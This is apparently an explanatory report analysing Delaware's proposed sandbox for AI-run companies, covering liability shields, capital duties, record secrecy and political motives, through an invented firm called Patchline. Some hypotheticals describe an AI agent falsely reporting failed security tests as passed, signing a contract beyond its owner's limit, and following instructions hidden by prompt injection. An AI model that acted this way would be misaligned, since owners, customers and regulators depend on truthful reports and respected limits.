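The shared end date leaves no time for closing companies. An AIC that is winding up may set a deadline for known creditors to submit claims, but must give them at least 120 days. If Patchline sent those notices on 16 April 2030, the earliest deadline would be 14 August, six weeks after the Act had expired. Creditors who got no notice could have up to three years. Mendwell's duty to keep records for two years would also outlast the law that created it. Courts might treat these rights and duties as surviving, but the draft has no clause preserving them. The secretary of state could leave some time for closing by opening the programme early,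 and the General Assembly could solve the problem by keeping the closing rules in force for longer.

### Would there be almost no human involvement?

People would have ten main roles in the life of an AIC:

| Role | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| People acting for the owner | Form and fund the AIC; choose, change or replace the agent; take profits; sue; dissolve the company; run it while it has no agent |
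| Member representative | Act for the owner and receive legal papers |
| Point of contact | Deal with the committee and the Administrator |
| Registered agent's staff | Accept legal papers in Delaware and pass them on |
| Sandbox Administrator | Review applications, inspect records, suspend a test, order an AIC to dissolve |
| Sandbox Committee | Admit applicants, set conditions, grant waivers, hear appeals against suspension |
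| State agency officials | Block waivers of the rules they enforce |
| Attorney general | Receive complaints and ask the court to dissolve an AIC |
| Court of Chancery judges | Settle disputes, dissolve an AIC, appoint a receiver |
| Receiver or legal representative | Close the AIC if the owner cannot |

Only the first three roles belong to the business itself, and one person could fill them all. The founder of a one-person LLC could be its sole decision-maker, member representative and point of contact. The draft requires a living person for the second and third roles, so an AIC in the sandbox could not operate without a human. It also bars one AIC from owning another. But an AIC could apparently own an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could apply to own a second AIC. The committee would have to spot and reject such a chain.

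"Almost no human involvement" fairly describes an AIC's daily business. Patchline's agent could set prices, sign contracts, hire suppliers and even pay profits to Mendwell without asking anyone. The phrase is misleading if applied to the company's whole existence, because humans decide whether it may exist, whether it sues and when it closes.

Some human attention would also be hard to avoid during the test. Mendwell must notice adverse events in order to report them, and it must check Patchline's accounts to keep enough money in the company. Its application must include a plan for monitoring the agent, but the draft sets no minimum, such as a weekly review or a human signature on large contracts. Mendwell could give most of the monitoring to a second AI agent, as long as an individual remained available to answer the state's letters.

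An owner who wanted closer control might have difficulty getting it. Suppose Mendwell's founders wrote in the operating agreement that they must approve every contract above $10,000. The agent has to follow the operating agreement, but the agreement cannot change the section that puts the manager in charge of the business, so somebody could argue that the approval rule is invalid. Requiring approval of every contract would also raise the question of whether the software still counted as an AI agent, because the draft defines one as software that acts "without routine human supervision". The law should make clear whether owners can require approval. The committee could help by making human approval a condition of admission, since its chapter of the draft takes priority over the rules for AICs.

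### What would the public be able to see?

Delaware's Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records. The draft would exempt every record of an applicant or participant that the Administrator or the committee receives in running the sandbox. This includes Mendwell's application, its periodic reports and any notice that its agent had caused harm. Officials could share these records with other state, federal and foreign regulators, grand juries and state auditors, but could not freely pass them to the General Assembly. The four legislators on the committee could read the records but would have to keep them confidential.

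The Delaware Code already excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information from public records. If a public body relies on this exemption to refuse to release a record, and someone challenges the refusal in a petition or lawsuit, the body may need to defend it with an affidavit (a sworn statement), according to the Delaware Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion 25 IB30* (2025). The draft's exemption applies regardless of what the record contains. If Patchline's agent deleted a customer's database, Mendwell's report of the accident would stay closed even if it contained no trade secret.

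No official explanation for this clause has surfaced. Delaware's Department of State declined to answer WHYY's questions about the proposal, including whether the state was paying Norm Ai. The most likely reason for the clause is that firms would hesitate to show regulators their software and business plans if competitors could then request copies. That concern is reasonable, but existing law already covers most of it. Firms might also report failures more honestly if the reports stayed private. This is somewhat persuasive, though the state could publish a summary of each failure without naming the company.

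The secrecy fits poorly with officials' first descriptions of the sandbox. In July 2025, the Delaware Office of the Governor promised an oversight structure that would ensure transparency and accountability. Callahan told the AI Commission that month that agents would be tested "with regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. But the draft provides for no public notice, comment period or hearing on an application. Quinn called transparency a big question for the proposal, and the draft's text supports that criticism.

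The public would still see the certificate of formation, which shows who owns an AIC and what it is for. They might also be able to request the order listing the rules the committee has waived, because the committee writes it and the secrecy clause covers applicants' records. But nobody would have to publish the order, so a rival repair firm might never learn that Patchline was exempt from a licence rule the rival had to follow.

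Courts would have little opportunity to correct the committee. They could not review its rules, or its decisions to admit, reject, suspend or expel a firm, under the state's Administrative Procedures Act, the usual way to challenge an agency. The draft adds that the decisions are not "otherwise appealable". A court might still hear a claim that the committee had violated the constitution, but a complaint that it had ignored evidence or misread the law would probably fail. The case for this is speed, since a long appeal could outlast a two-year test, and an operator could use one to delay a suspension. That reasoning is much stronger for emergency suspensions than for admissions, where a few weeks in court would endanger nobody.

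Christopher Bruner, a business law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the fallout from AI-governed companies. This is too harsh on the procedure, which covers admission, reporting and shutdown in some detail, but fairer about how much the draft leaves to the committee, including the definition of an adverse event, the content of periodic reports and any technical standard for the agent. The public would have to trust the committee to handle these well, with few ways to check.

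The committee's final report is supposed to be the main check, but it could arrive too late. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the programme would leave the General Assembly "a full record" for deciding what to do next. The committee has up to six months after the last test ends to publish its findings. If that test ended on 30 June 2030, the report would be due at the end of December, half a year after the Act expired. Legislators would have to vote on extending the law before seeing the report. The committee may publish interim reports with test results, and the General Assembly could require one several months before the vote.

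## Who would pay if an AI-run company caused harm?

An AIC would owe compensation for harm it caused and pay it from its own money. If that money ran out, the June draft points to two conflicting answers on whether the owner must pay the rest. The difference could be millions of dollars in a single case, and no explanation of the conflict from the drafters has surfaced.

Patchline, the invented software-repair AIC that Mendwell LLC owns, can serve as the example again.

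### How the shield works

Section 81-303 of the Delaware General Assembly draft begins with the usual LLC liability shield. Mendwell does not owe Patchline's debts "solely by reason of being or acting as a member". This protection continues after Patchline dissolves, and sloppy paperwork alone does not remove it.

The word "solely" leaves Mendwell liable for its own conduct. If its founders see from the records that the agent is damaging customers' files and let it continue, a customer can sue Mendwell for that decision.

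The section then protects the owner against two further arguments, but only if Patchline was adequately capitalized when the harmful act occurred. A victim's lawyer might argue that Patchline was Mendwell's agent in the older legal sense, someone who acts on another's behalf, as an employee acts for an employer. Or the lawyer might argue that Patchline was Mendwell's instrument, with no real independence. Both arguments are easy to make against an AIC because the owner picks the software and owns the whole company.

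An owner who uses an AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law is liable even if the AIC is well funded. The owner is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. For example, if Patchline's certificate describes software repair and Mendwell knowingly lets the agent trade shares, Mendwell can be held liable. The draft doesn't specify how much Mendwell would owe, but presumably it would owe for the harm from the share trading, not for every unpaid bill.

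The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly. The term covers deliberate violations, but also violations by someone who should have known that the law prohibits that kind of conduct. It is unclear whose knowledge counts. Suppose the agent copies another firm's protected code into customers' programs and nobody at Mendwell notices. Mendwell may be safe if only its own knowledge matters, but if the agent's knowledge also counts, the exception could cover a large share of what goes wrong. However, the owner must have "used" the AIC to break the law, which suggests that the owner must have been involved in some way.

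Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the shield would exist "only for participants that follow the rules", but Section 81-303 gives owners more protection than that. A late report or an incomplete log could lead the state to end the test, but it would not by itself make Mendwell pay Patchline's debts.

### When does an AIC have enough money?

An AIC is adequately capitalized only if it meets all five of these conditions:

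- It can continue as a going concern, which means it can stay in business.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in.
- It can pay its debts as they come due in the ordinary course of its activities.
- Its total assets are greater than its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. The liabilities include contingent ones, which depend on something that has not happened yet, such as a court ruling.
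- Its cash and cash equivalents, such as very short-term securities, at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The secretary of state sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure or formula for it, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose the minimum is $250,000, and Patchline has $400,000 in cash, no other assets, and debts of $100,000. It needs more than $350,000 in assets and has $400,000, and its cash is above $250,000. If it also meets the other three conditions, it passes.

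Mendwell could not be sure of this just by checking its bank balance, because "sufficient capital" is not a fixed amount and a court would apply the phrase after something had gone wrong. A judge might find it hard to call $400,000 sufficient for a business that had just caused a $3 million loss. Mendwell would reply that the test is whether its capital was sufficient at the time of the act, when the loss still seemed unlikely.

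### Would the owner have to cover a $3 million loss?

A faulty repair now wipes several customers' order records, costing them a combined $3 million. Patchline owes $3.1 million in total and has $400,000. If nobody else has to pay and the creditors share the money in proportion to their claims, each gets about 13 cents on the dollar. The customers receive roughly $387,000 before legal costs, and Mendwell loses only what it invested.

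Two other sections of the draft point to a very different result. Section 81-402 requires Mendwell to add whatever capital Patchline needs to stay adequately capitalized. Section 81-403 makes Mendwell liable to Patchline for that money and lets creditors enforce the duty on Patchline's behalf.

After the accident, Patchline would need assets of more than $3.35 million, which is its $3.1 million of liabilities plus the $250,000 minimum. It has $400,000, so Mendwell would have to add more than $2.95 million. Patchline could then pay everyone it owes in full. The customers could not sue Mendwell for Patchline's debt, but they could make Mendwell give Patchline the money to pay it, which would nearly undo the liability shield.

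The top-up might be smaller while the customers' lawsuit was undecided, because the draft doesn't explain how to value a contingent liability. If a court valued a 50% chance of losing $3 million at $1.5 million, the top-up would be just over $1.45 million.

Mendwell's lawyers would point to section 81-303(a), which protects the member from paying the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". Paying money into Patchline so it can compensate its customers looks very much like an indirect contribution. But the drafters may not have chosen those words with the top-up duty in mind, since Pennsylvania's law on ordinary LLCs, as reproduced by CounselStack, contains the same phrase.

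Other parts of the bill give Mendwell a better argument. If an owner always had to cover the loss, there would be little reason to protect the owner from the claim that the AIC was its instrument, or to make exceptions for fraud. An owner that takes out profits the AIC cannot spare has to return them only if the owner knew the payment broke the rules. That limit makes little sense if the owner must put the money back into the company anyway.

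The customers would answer that the top-up is a debt Mendwell itself owes to Patchline, not one of Patchline's debts, so the shield does not apply. They could add that the test counts contingent liabilities and that creditors have an express right to enforce the duty. Creditors would seldom need that right unless the company could not pay them.

Mendwell might try to end the duty by dissolving Patchline immediately. The draft lets a dissolved AIC keep operating for a reasonable time to get the best value for its assets, but contains no rule on whether the owner must still keep it adequately capitalized. A court could decide that the duty ended when Patchline dissolved, or that Mendwell already owed the money on the day of the accident.

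The promoters' public statements don't settle the question. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the owner is shielded "except where it fails to capitalize the company", which could refer to the first payment or to every later one. Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the shield is meant to ensure that owners "are not automatically liable" for the company's debts. That fits a limited duty better. The drafters probably meant owners to replace money that the business uses up in ordinary trading, not to guarantee compensation for every accident. But the customers' reading has enough support in the text that Mendwell couldn't safely ignore it.

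Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection. Jenkins doesn't give Lipton's reasons, but the top-up duty would be a good one.

The General Assembly could resolve the conflict in one sentence. It could cap the top-up, perhaps at the minimum capital amount, which would give owners certainty but leave some victims unpaid. It could instead state that the duty covers harm to others, which would protect victims but discourage applicants, since Zeberkiewicz described the shield as the incentive to join.

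Even a full top-up duty would not guarantee payment, because Mendwell is itself an LLC and its founders would not be personally liable for its debt to Patchline. If Mendwell had $600,000 and no other creditors, Patchline would end up with $1 million to cover $3.1 million of claims, or about 32 cents on the dollar. Mendwell must prove that it is itself adequately capitalized when it applies, but no clause requires it to stay that way. A large company could set up a thinly funded LLC to own its AIC. The Sandbox Committee could prevent this by requiring a guarantee from the parent company as a condition of admission.

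### What if the company was short of money?

Suppose instead that Patchline had only $200,000 in cash on the day of the faulty repair, with the same debts and minimum. It needed more than $350,000 in assets and at least $250,000 in cash, so it was not adequately capitalized.

This removes Mendwell's extra protection but leaves the general shield in place, so Mendwell is not automatically liable for the $3 million, although the promoters' summary in Fortune could suggest that it is. The customers may now try to prove that Patchline was Mendwell's agent or instrument. If they succeed, Mendwell owes the full $3 million. Otherwise, they can still make Mendwell pay in the amount that was missing before the accident, just over $150,000.

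| | $400,000 in cash | $200,000 in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Was Patchline adequately capitalized? | Yes | No |
| Can customers hold Mendwell liable just by proving that Patchline was its agent or instrument? | No | Yes |
| Top-up if the duty excludes the $3 million loss | Nothing | More than $150,000 |
| Creditors' share in that case | About 13 cents on the dollar | About 11 cents on the dollar |
| Top-up if the duty includes the loss | More than $2.95 million | More than $3.15 million |

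With debts of $100,000, Patchline would fail if it had $350,000 and pass if it had one dollar more. The AI agent controls most of the spending. If Patchline started a Monday with $400,000 and the agent spent $60,000 on computing power by noon, Mendwell would have weaker protection for whatever the agent did that afternoon, even if nobody at Mendwell knew about the purchase. A careful owner would therefore keep a large reserve.

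Another problem is that an AIC must reimburse its member for amounts the member incurs in a lawsuit because of its role as member. The exceptions cover disloyalty or carelessness toward the AIC and improper payouts, but not the top-up duty. Under a literal reading, Mendwell could lose a lawsuit over the missing $150,000, pay it into Patchline, and then ask Patchline to repay it. A court would probably reject this circular claim, but the final bill should rule it out.

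### What does an AI agent know or intend?

Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended. In a fraud case, the victim must generally show that the speaker knew a statement was false and meant the victim to rely on it. Suppose Patchline's agent tells a customer that a program has passed its security tests, when the agent's own records show that it failed. Because the law does not recognise software as having a mind, a court would ask what a human manager knew. If nobody at Mendwell had seen the test results, Patchline could argue that no one had lied and so there was no fraud.

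The rule that makes employers pay for harm done by their employees has a similar gap. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the rule applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a wrongful act for which the victim can sue. If the law does not treat software as able to commit a tort, it is hard to use this rule to make a company pay.

Section 81-103 fills these gaps with presumptions, which a court accepts at the start without proof. The court would presume that both the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. In the fraud case, the court would therefore start by presuming that Patchline knew about the failed test.

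The presumption of knowledge is very broad. A model trained on much of the public internet might be able to draw a warning about a software flaw from an old forum post. A human repairer could truthfully deny having seen that post, but Patchline would find it much harder to do so.

The presumption of intent is harsher than the way courts usually treat people. A driver who looks at a phone can foresee a crash without intending one. If Patchline's agent carelessly deleted a customer's database, the court would start by presuming that the agent meant to cause the damage.

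The wording leaves some doubt about whether an AIC could prove otherwise. The draft uses "presumed", which normally allows a company to bring contrary evidence. But another line in the same section refers to the knowledge rule with the phrase "is deemed to know", and lawyers often use "deemed" for a fact that nobody may dispute.

LawAI also warns that mapping AI systems' actions onto human ones could hide important differences between them. The draft's "ordinarily prudent person" test is open to this criticism, because an agent that can check thousands of programs in minutes might foresee a failure that no careful human would. But judges have long experience deciding what a prudent person would foresee, so the test is at least usable during a short trial.

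The presumptions would make it easier to win a case against Patchline, but Patchline would have no more money to pay damages. They apply to the agent and the AIC, not to Mendwell, and would matter to Mendwell mainly if a court decided that the agent's knowledge could make a violation "willful".

### Contracts the agent should not have signed

An agent can also cause losses by making a deal its owner never wanted. Suppose Mendwell tells Patchline's agent not to sign any contract above $10,000, and it signs one for $90,000 of server time. The draft makes the manager an agent of the company in the legal sense, and it does not require proof that the agent acted within its authority before a contract binds the company. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* therefore goes too far when it argues that a contract would bind an AIC only if its compliance system could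 prove this. The article itself concludes that if a compliance check failed silently, the AIC would probably still owe a supplier that had no way of knowing about the limit, and in that case Patchline would owe the $90,000.

A customer is worse off if they buy a service outside the company's stated purpose. An AIC has the power to act only within that purpose, and the plan treats everyone who deals with an AIC as knowing what is in its public filings. If a customer paid Patchline to prepare a tax return and the return was wrong, Patchline might argue that it had no power to make the contract. The customer could sue Mendwell instead, but would have to show that Mendwell caused or allowed the tax work and knew or should have known that it was outside the purpose.

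The Innovation Attorney also asks whether the agent's activity log could be used to defeat the shield. It could, if the log showed that Mendwell had received a warning and done nothing. This could encourage owners not to monitor their agents. A court might treat a failure to monitor as careless in itself, but a minimum monitoring rule in the bill would be more reliable.

### Is an ordinary LLC any better for victims?

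Mendwell could put the same repair business in an ordinary LLC. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets a sole owner join an LLC without contributing anything and shields the owner from the company's debts, "whether arising in contract, tort or otherwise". The LLC could have $5,000 in the bank when it caused the $3 million loss, and its owner would have no general duty to add more.

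The customers could ask a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means setting the shield aside and holding the owner liable. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2026 that this remedy "lacks coherence and consistency" and that nobody knows when a court will grant it. In *The Delaware LLC is Not a Corporation*, the law firm MG+M argues that LLCs need a different test from corporations.

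An AIC faces stricter funding rules than an ordinary LLC. Its owner must fund it at the outset, keep it funded, and keep it within its stated purpose. Zeberkiewicz's comparison with "any limited liability company" therefore understates what the draft requires of owners. Comer's worry that owners would escape responsibility also applies to ordinary LLCs.

Victims of an AIC would still lose two options. They could not sue a human manager for carelessness, because there isn't one. If the AIC was adequately capitalized, they also could not argue that it was merely the owner's instrument, as victims of an LLC can at least try to do. Whether the required capital makes up for this depends on the size of the loss. A $250,000 minimum would be more than enough if a typical accident cost $20,000, but it would cover less than a tenth of a $3 million loss.

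Jenkins, who blogs about company law, asked why anyone would want a legal entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability". Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the bill, had come closest to giving an official answer a month earlier, when he told a meeting in June that AI agents were already doing business and that no one was clearly accountable when things went wrong. An AIC would at least give victims a named owner and a company with some money.

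Callahan's reply works best for anonymous agents, because the victims of a known firm already have somebody to sue. Jenkins's joke contains a fair point about very large risks. No realistic minimum would cover $500 million of damage, so the committee should not admit a business that could cause that much unless it has insurance or a guarantee from a much richer company.

### People who never dealt with the company

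Customers can protect themselves before they hire an AIC by asking for a deposit or a guarantee, or by choosing another supplier. The clinic patients in the earlier example, whose records hackers stole because of Patchline's faulty repair, could do none of this and may never have heard of Patchline.

They could still sue. Delaware law would normally determine whether Patchline owed them anything, unless the usual rules for choosing between states' laws required another state's law. For patients in Ohio, an Ohio court might apply Ohio law to decide whether Patchline had been careless. Under the draft, Delaware law would determine whether Mendwell must pay Patchline's debts.

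The Ohio court might not accept that. The Innovation Attorney reports that scholars have begun to ask whether other states' courts would respect an AIC's shield when one of their own residents sues. Courts generally respect the shield of an ordinary company from another state, but a judge might hesitate to do the same for a form of company that no other state has created, especially if the victims had never agreed to deal with it.

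The patients would have another argument even in Delaware. Before dealing with customers, Patchline must tell them that it and Mendwell have liability protections "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation". The patients made no transaction with Patchline, so their lawyer could argue that the protections do not apply to them. Mendwell would answer that the harm came from a repair Patchline sold to somebody else, and that section 81-303 has no such limit. Mendwell's answer seems stronger, but lawmakers should decide whether strangers ought to bear the same risk as customers.

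It is also unclear whether the patients could have a jury trial. The Court of Chancery, which does not use juries, would have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes "in connection with" an AIC's sandbox transactions. Customers accept that jurisdiction by doing business after receiving the disclosures, but the clause is not expressly limited to customers.

Strangers are also more likely to discover the harm late. Suppose Patchline closed before anyone noticed the theft, paid its $100,000 of debts and returned the remaining $300,000 to Mendwell. If the patients then brought claims worth $3 million, the closing rules would let them recover at most that $300,000 from Mendwell. If Patchline had published a newspaper notice of its closing, they would have to sue within three years of the notice. An AIC that is closing may ask the court to set money aside for unknown victims, but it does not have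 to.

### Would insurance pay?

The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. A $5 million liability policy that covered AI errors would pay for the $3 million loss, minus any deductible, so Mendwell would not need to keep millions of dollars idle in Patchline's account.

Insurance could also add a check that the bill lacks, because an insurer would want to know how often the agent makes mistakes and whether the off switch works before setting a price. The Sandbox Committee could require companies to have insurance before admitting them, with higher coverage limits for riskier businesses.

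Insurers have almost no record of AI-run companies on which to base a price. They might refuse to cover them, or exclude the errors that worry customers. According to The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, the AIC arguably presents "an entirely new challenge" for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the people who run a company against claims over their decisions. An AIC has no directors or officers to insure. The draft's presumption of intent could also limit coverage, because liability policies commonly exclude harm that the policyholder intended.

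If no insurer would cover a proposed AIC, that would suggest to the committee that either the business was too risky or nobody yet understood the risk.

### Could victims sue the agent's developer?

The shield in section 81-303 protects only the member. The draft does not protect the firm that built the AI agent, so victims could try to show that the agent was defective or that the firm was careless.

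A developer's documents could be important evidence. System cards are reports that developers publish about how their models perform. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains how plaintiffs and defendants use them in cases such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, a wrongful death lawsuit, to show what a company knew and whether its safeguards were adequate. Suppose the developer of Patchline's model had warned in its system card that the model sometimes reported failed tests as passed. The customers could argue that the developer had sold a product it knew was unreliable. The developer would reply that it had warned Mendwell, and the customers could then use the same warning against Mendwell.

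Liability is harder to assign when neither firm made an obvious mistake. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. The article questions whether the user should bear the cost if the attack causes a third party a loss and the user could not have foreseen it, and asks who is to blame if victims cannot sue the developer.

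An AIC would make that question more pressing, because the user is a company with limited money and no human manager. Mendwell may also change the agent's abilities and training after it buys the software, and the developer could then blame those changes. The draft requires Mendwell to keep the agent's inputs and outputs, so the victims' experts could at least look for the hidden instructions and see what the agent did with them.

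## Why does Delaware want AI-run companies?

Supporters argue that AI agents will do business whatever Delaware decides, so the state should bring them under its company law while there are still few of them to watch. They also expect AICs to earn money for Delaware and help it stay attractive to companies.

### The supporters' case

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez made the fullest case for AI-run companies in a July 2026 Fortune article. Nay had asked in a 2023 Science paper what the law should do once software made contracts and paid suppliers by itself. Both think AI is now capable enough to make that question urgent. They reject a ban because they expect the technology and the people behind it to get around one.

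They propose to "wrap AI in legal form" instead, which they say would give responsibility and damages "a defined target". Someone who loses money to an agent would know whom to sue, and a court could use the company's log to see what had happened.

They also appeal to history, and they expect the AIC to matter more than three earlier kinds of company that met opposition at first and then spread widely. These are the modern corporation; the series LLC, which keeps several pools of assets and debts separate inside one company; and the public benefit corporation, which seeks profit while committing itself to a public purpose.

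Finally, they want to learn from a small trial before writing permanent rules. Officials would watch real transactions by companies with financial backing, and could shut down any that went wrong. "That's the whole reason to test it," Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June, according to Spotlight Delaware.

Callahan told a June meeting of the committee he chairs that what it was planning for was already happening. He cited the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he said was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He argued that technology companies would carry on regardless, and that the lack of a clearly accountable party was a problem for "ordinary Delawareans" and others who did business with them.

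### Is anyone accountable now?

Callahan's example supports his claim that agents are already at work, but it is a poor example of missing accountability. If an agent at Morgan Stanley places a bad order, the bank has to honour it, and the bank is easy to find. Ordinary Delawareans would gain little from the sandbox at first, because its AICs could deal only with organisations.

The argument is stronger for anonymous agents. Suppose such an agent sells market research and takes payment into a digital wallet. One firm trained the model, another wrote the agent's software, a third rents out the servers, and nobody admits to owning the wallet. A customer who paid $30,000 for made-up data would first have to work out whom to sue. If the agent operated through an AIC, the customer would already know.

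An AIC could leave those who do business with a known firm worse off. If a company worth billions moved its purchasing agent into an AIC holding $1 million, suppliers would still know whom to sue but could recover much less money, unless the courts broadly interpreted the owner's duty to top up the AIC's capital.

The draft's presumptions about what an agent knew and intended are useful to victims. But Delaware could apply them to every company that uses an AI agent, without creating a new kind of company or giving owners extra protection. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not discuss that option, and compare the AIC only with a ban or with letting the activity move elsewhere.

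Their history is selective too, since it lists three successful company forms without showing how many others failed. People ran the businesses in all three, so the examples show that lawyers and investors can get used to a new structure, but they are weak evidence that an AI agent can manage a company safely.

### Would firms that want anonymity join?

Zeberkiewicz described the liability shield as the incentive to take part. But anonymous operators already have some protection, because creditors cannot collect from an owner they cannot identify. Joining the programme would remove that protection, so the incentive is weakest for the people the Fortune article warns about, who would run agents offshore or on anonymous systems.

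Supporters could more convincingly argue that if registered AICs became common, banks, insurers and large buyers might refuse to deal with an agent that had no registered company behind it. Anonymous agents would then lose business even though their operators never applied for anything. This could plausibly work if AICs were permanent and numerous, but a short trial with a few dozen companies would be too small to change how other businesses choose their suppliers.

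The warning about activity moving offshore also lacks evidence so far. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not name any business that has left the United States, or plans to, because it cannot form an AIC. Dropping the bill would not ban anything either, since firms could still use agents inside ordinary companies.

Those firms already have a liability shield, with fewer conditions than an AIC would have. An AIC would offer them some extra protection, possible waivers of state rules, and certainty that an AI agent may legally manage the company. That certainty may be worth less than it seems, since Nay's own 2023 paper argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an agent from running a company.

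The extra protection might appeal most to firms that expect their agents to cause trouble. The duty to keep an AIC funded would deter some of these firms. The Sandbox Committee could reject others, but only if it asked why they didn't want to use an ordinary LLC.

### What could lawmakers learn from a trial?

A trial could answer practical questions that a legislature would otherwise have to guess at. Applicants must explain how the state would regulate their business outside the sandbox and list the rules they want waived, so their applications would show which Delaware laws get in the way. Officials could also see how often owners have to step in, whether insurers will sell cover, and how much capital a typical AIC uses up.

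Lawmakers would learn much less from the trial about how AICs would behave under a permanent law open to everyone. The companies in the trial would belong to volunteers who had shown that they had money and persuaded a committee that they understood the risks. These owners would also know that officials could inspect the companies' records at any time. A later AIC might have a careless owner, a cheaper model and no oversight.

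Bad results would therefore be more informative than good ones. If AICs with careful, well-funded owners kept breaking contracts or losing customers' data, lawmakers could reasonably expect worse from AICs without such owners. If they behaved well, that might be because of the agents or because of the selection and supervision.

A small trial could also miss a serious danger by luck. Suppose the committee admits 20 AICs, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a major accident during its test. There is about a 36% chance that none of them does. The General Assembly could then see a perfect record and allow thousands of companies, of which about one in 20 would cause a major accident over a similar period. Several AICs might also use the same model and share its flaws, in which case the trial would provide even less evidence.

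The committee could learn more from the trial by collecting the same information from some ordinary companies that use agents but have human managers. Otherwise, if 10% of the AI-run companies failed, nobody would know whether human-run firms in the same business did better. The committee could also admit a few smaller, less experienced firms if insurance or a guarantee covered their customers. The draft allows both steps but doesn't require them.

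### How much money would AICs bring in?

Patibanda-Sanchez has been open about the financial motive. She told the AI Commission in June that turning the AIC into a new entity form would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues." Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware.

If each AIC brought in $1,000 a year, Delaware would need 20,000 of them to add 1%, or $20 million, to that $2 billion. That is roughly 1% of the more than 2 million companies registered there, which also bring in about $1,000 each on average. AICs would have to become very common before they made much difference to the budget.

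The trial itself would earn the state almost nothing. Fifty AICs would pay $50,000 a year in total, or 0.0025% of $2 billion. The Delaware General Assembly draft also requires the application fee to reflect the cost of running the programme, so the state could not profit from it. Patchline, formed in February 2028, would owe no annual tax until 1 June 2029.

The long-term gain is harder to estimate. Some owners would form an AIC instead of an ordinary company, and from them Delaware would gain only the difference between the two payments. But every sandbox applicant must be a Delaware entity, so a firm from elsewhere would have to register a second company to apply. Owners might also form many more AICs than human-run companies if AICs needed no staff. The tax on 100,000 AICs would raise $100 million a year, a 5% increase.

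If an AIC became insolvent, the state would also collect its tax ahead of other creditors, including any customer whose data the AIC had destroyed, though the amount is small.

Money is therefore a weak explanation for the trial but a much better one for making AICs permanent. That financial interest could affect how officials judge the results. The secretary of state would run the programme, chair the committee that reports on it, and oversee the registration business that could grow if the report is favourable.

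### The competition for companies

Delaware could lose more from companies leaving than it could soon gain from AICs. If it lost 1% of its income from companies, it would need the tax from those same 20,000 AICs to replace it.

Delaware can lose companies to other states because a company can change its legal home without moving its offices or staff. Spotlight Delaware notes that the AIC proposal comes as the state tries to remain the leading home for companies after Elon Musk and others attacked its reputation. Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package. Texas opened a specialist business court the same year to compete with Delaware's, which is one of the state's main attractions for companies.

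From the beginning, officials presented the sandbox as a way for Delaware to stay ahead. In the state's July 2025 announcement on Delaware News, Stephanie Hansen, a state senator on the AI Commission, spoke of "putting Delaware ahead of other states" in using AI agents for corporate governance. Patibanda-Sanchez told AI companies that "if you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be."

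Moving first could help Delaware because its judges would begin to settle how the law applies to AI managers. Lawyers and investors tend to prefer a state where past rulings make future ones easier to predict.

But Delaware's history suggests that a state can start later and still overtake the leader. In the 1890s, New Jersey was the state where big American companies preferred to incorporate. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899 and overtook it after New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913. Another state could overtake Delaware on AICs by waiting for its results and then offering a similar company with lower capital requirements and no committee. Delaware would then be under pressure to relax its own safeguards.

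A failed trial could also hurt Delaware's existing business. Companies choose the state largely because its law is predictable, and a widely reported disaster involving an AIC could damage its reputation for predictability.

### What is Norm Ai's role?

Norm Ai turns laws and regulations into AI agents that carry out legal and compliance work, mainly for financial firms. Nay founded it in 2023 after more than a decade of research on AI and law, according to LawNext's *Norm Ai hits unicorn status with $120M Series C* (2026). An affiliated law firm, Norm Law, uses the agents to serve clients, with senior lawyers supervising.

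On 7 July 2026, six days before the Fortune article first appeared, Norm Ai (2026) announced that it had raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion. In the announcement, which does not mention Delaware, Norm Ai said that companies increasingly use its technology to supervise other AI agents in regulated work, and that it will spend some of the new money on developing those supervisory agents.

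That product would suit AICs well, because an owner like Mendwell could buy a second agent to monitor the first. Norm Law could also advise applicants. The draft doesn't stop a firm that helped shape the programme from selling services to participants or applying to join, although the state's general ethics rules might limit what the firm's staff could do on the committee.

How Norm Ai came to lead the partnership is unclear. No public record of a competition, a contract or a payment has surfaced.

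Accounts also differ on what the partnership covers. The Fortune article says it is developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs", which could mean recruiting firms and writing guidance for them. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes the whole initiative as the work of a partnership led by Norm Ai with the secretary of state's office. The Next Web credits Norm Ai with helping to design the new entity, but cites no drafting record.

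Fortune first published the article on 13 July under the headline *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). By the next day, the headline named only Delaware as proposing to test the AIC. The change may mean very little, because the text still described Norm Ai as leading the partnership and editors often change headlines. Norm Ai kept the earlier emphasis when it reposted the article on its own site, describing the piece as announcing its partnership with the state "proposing the AIC".

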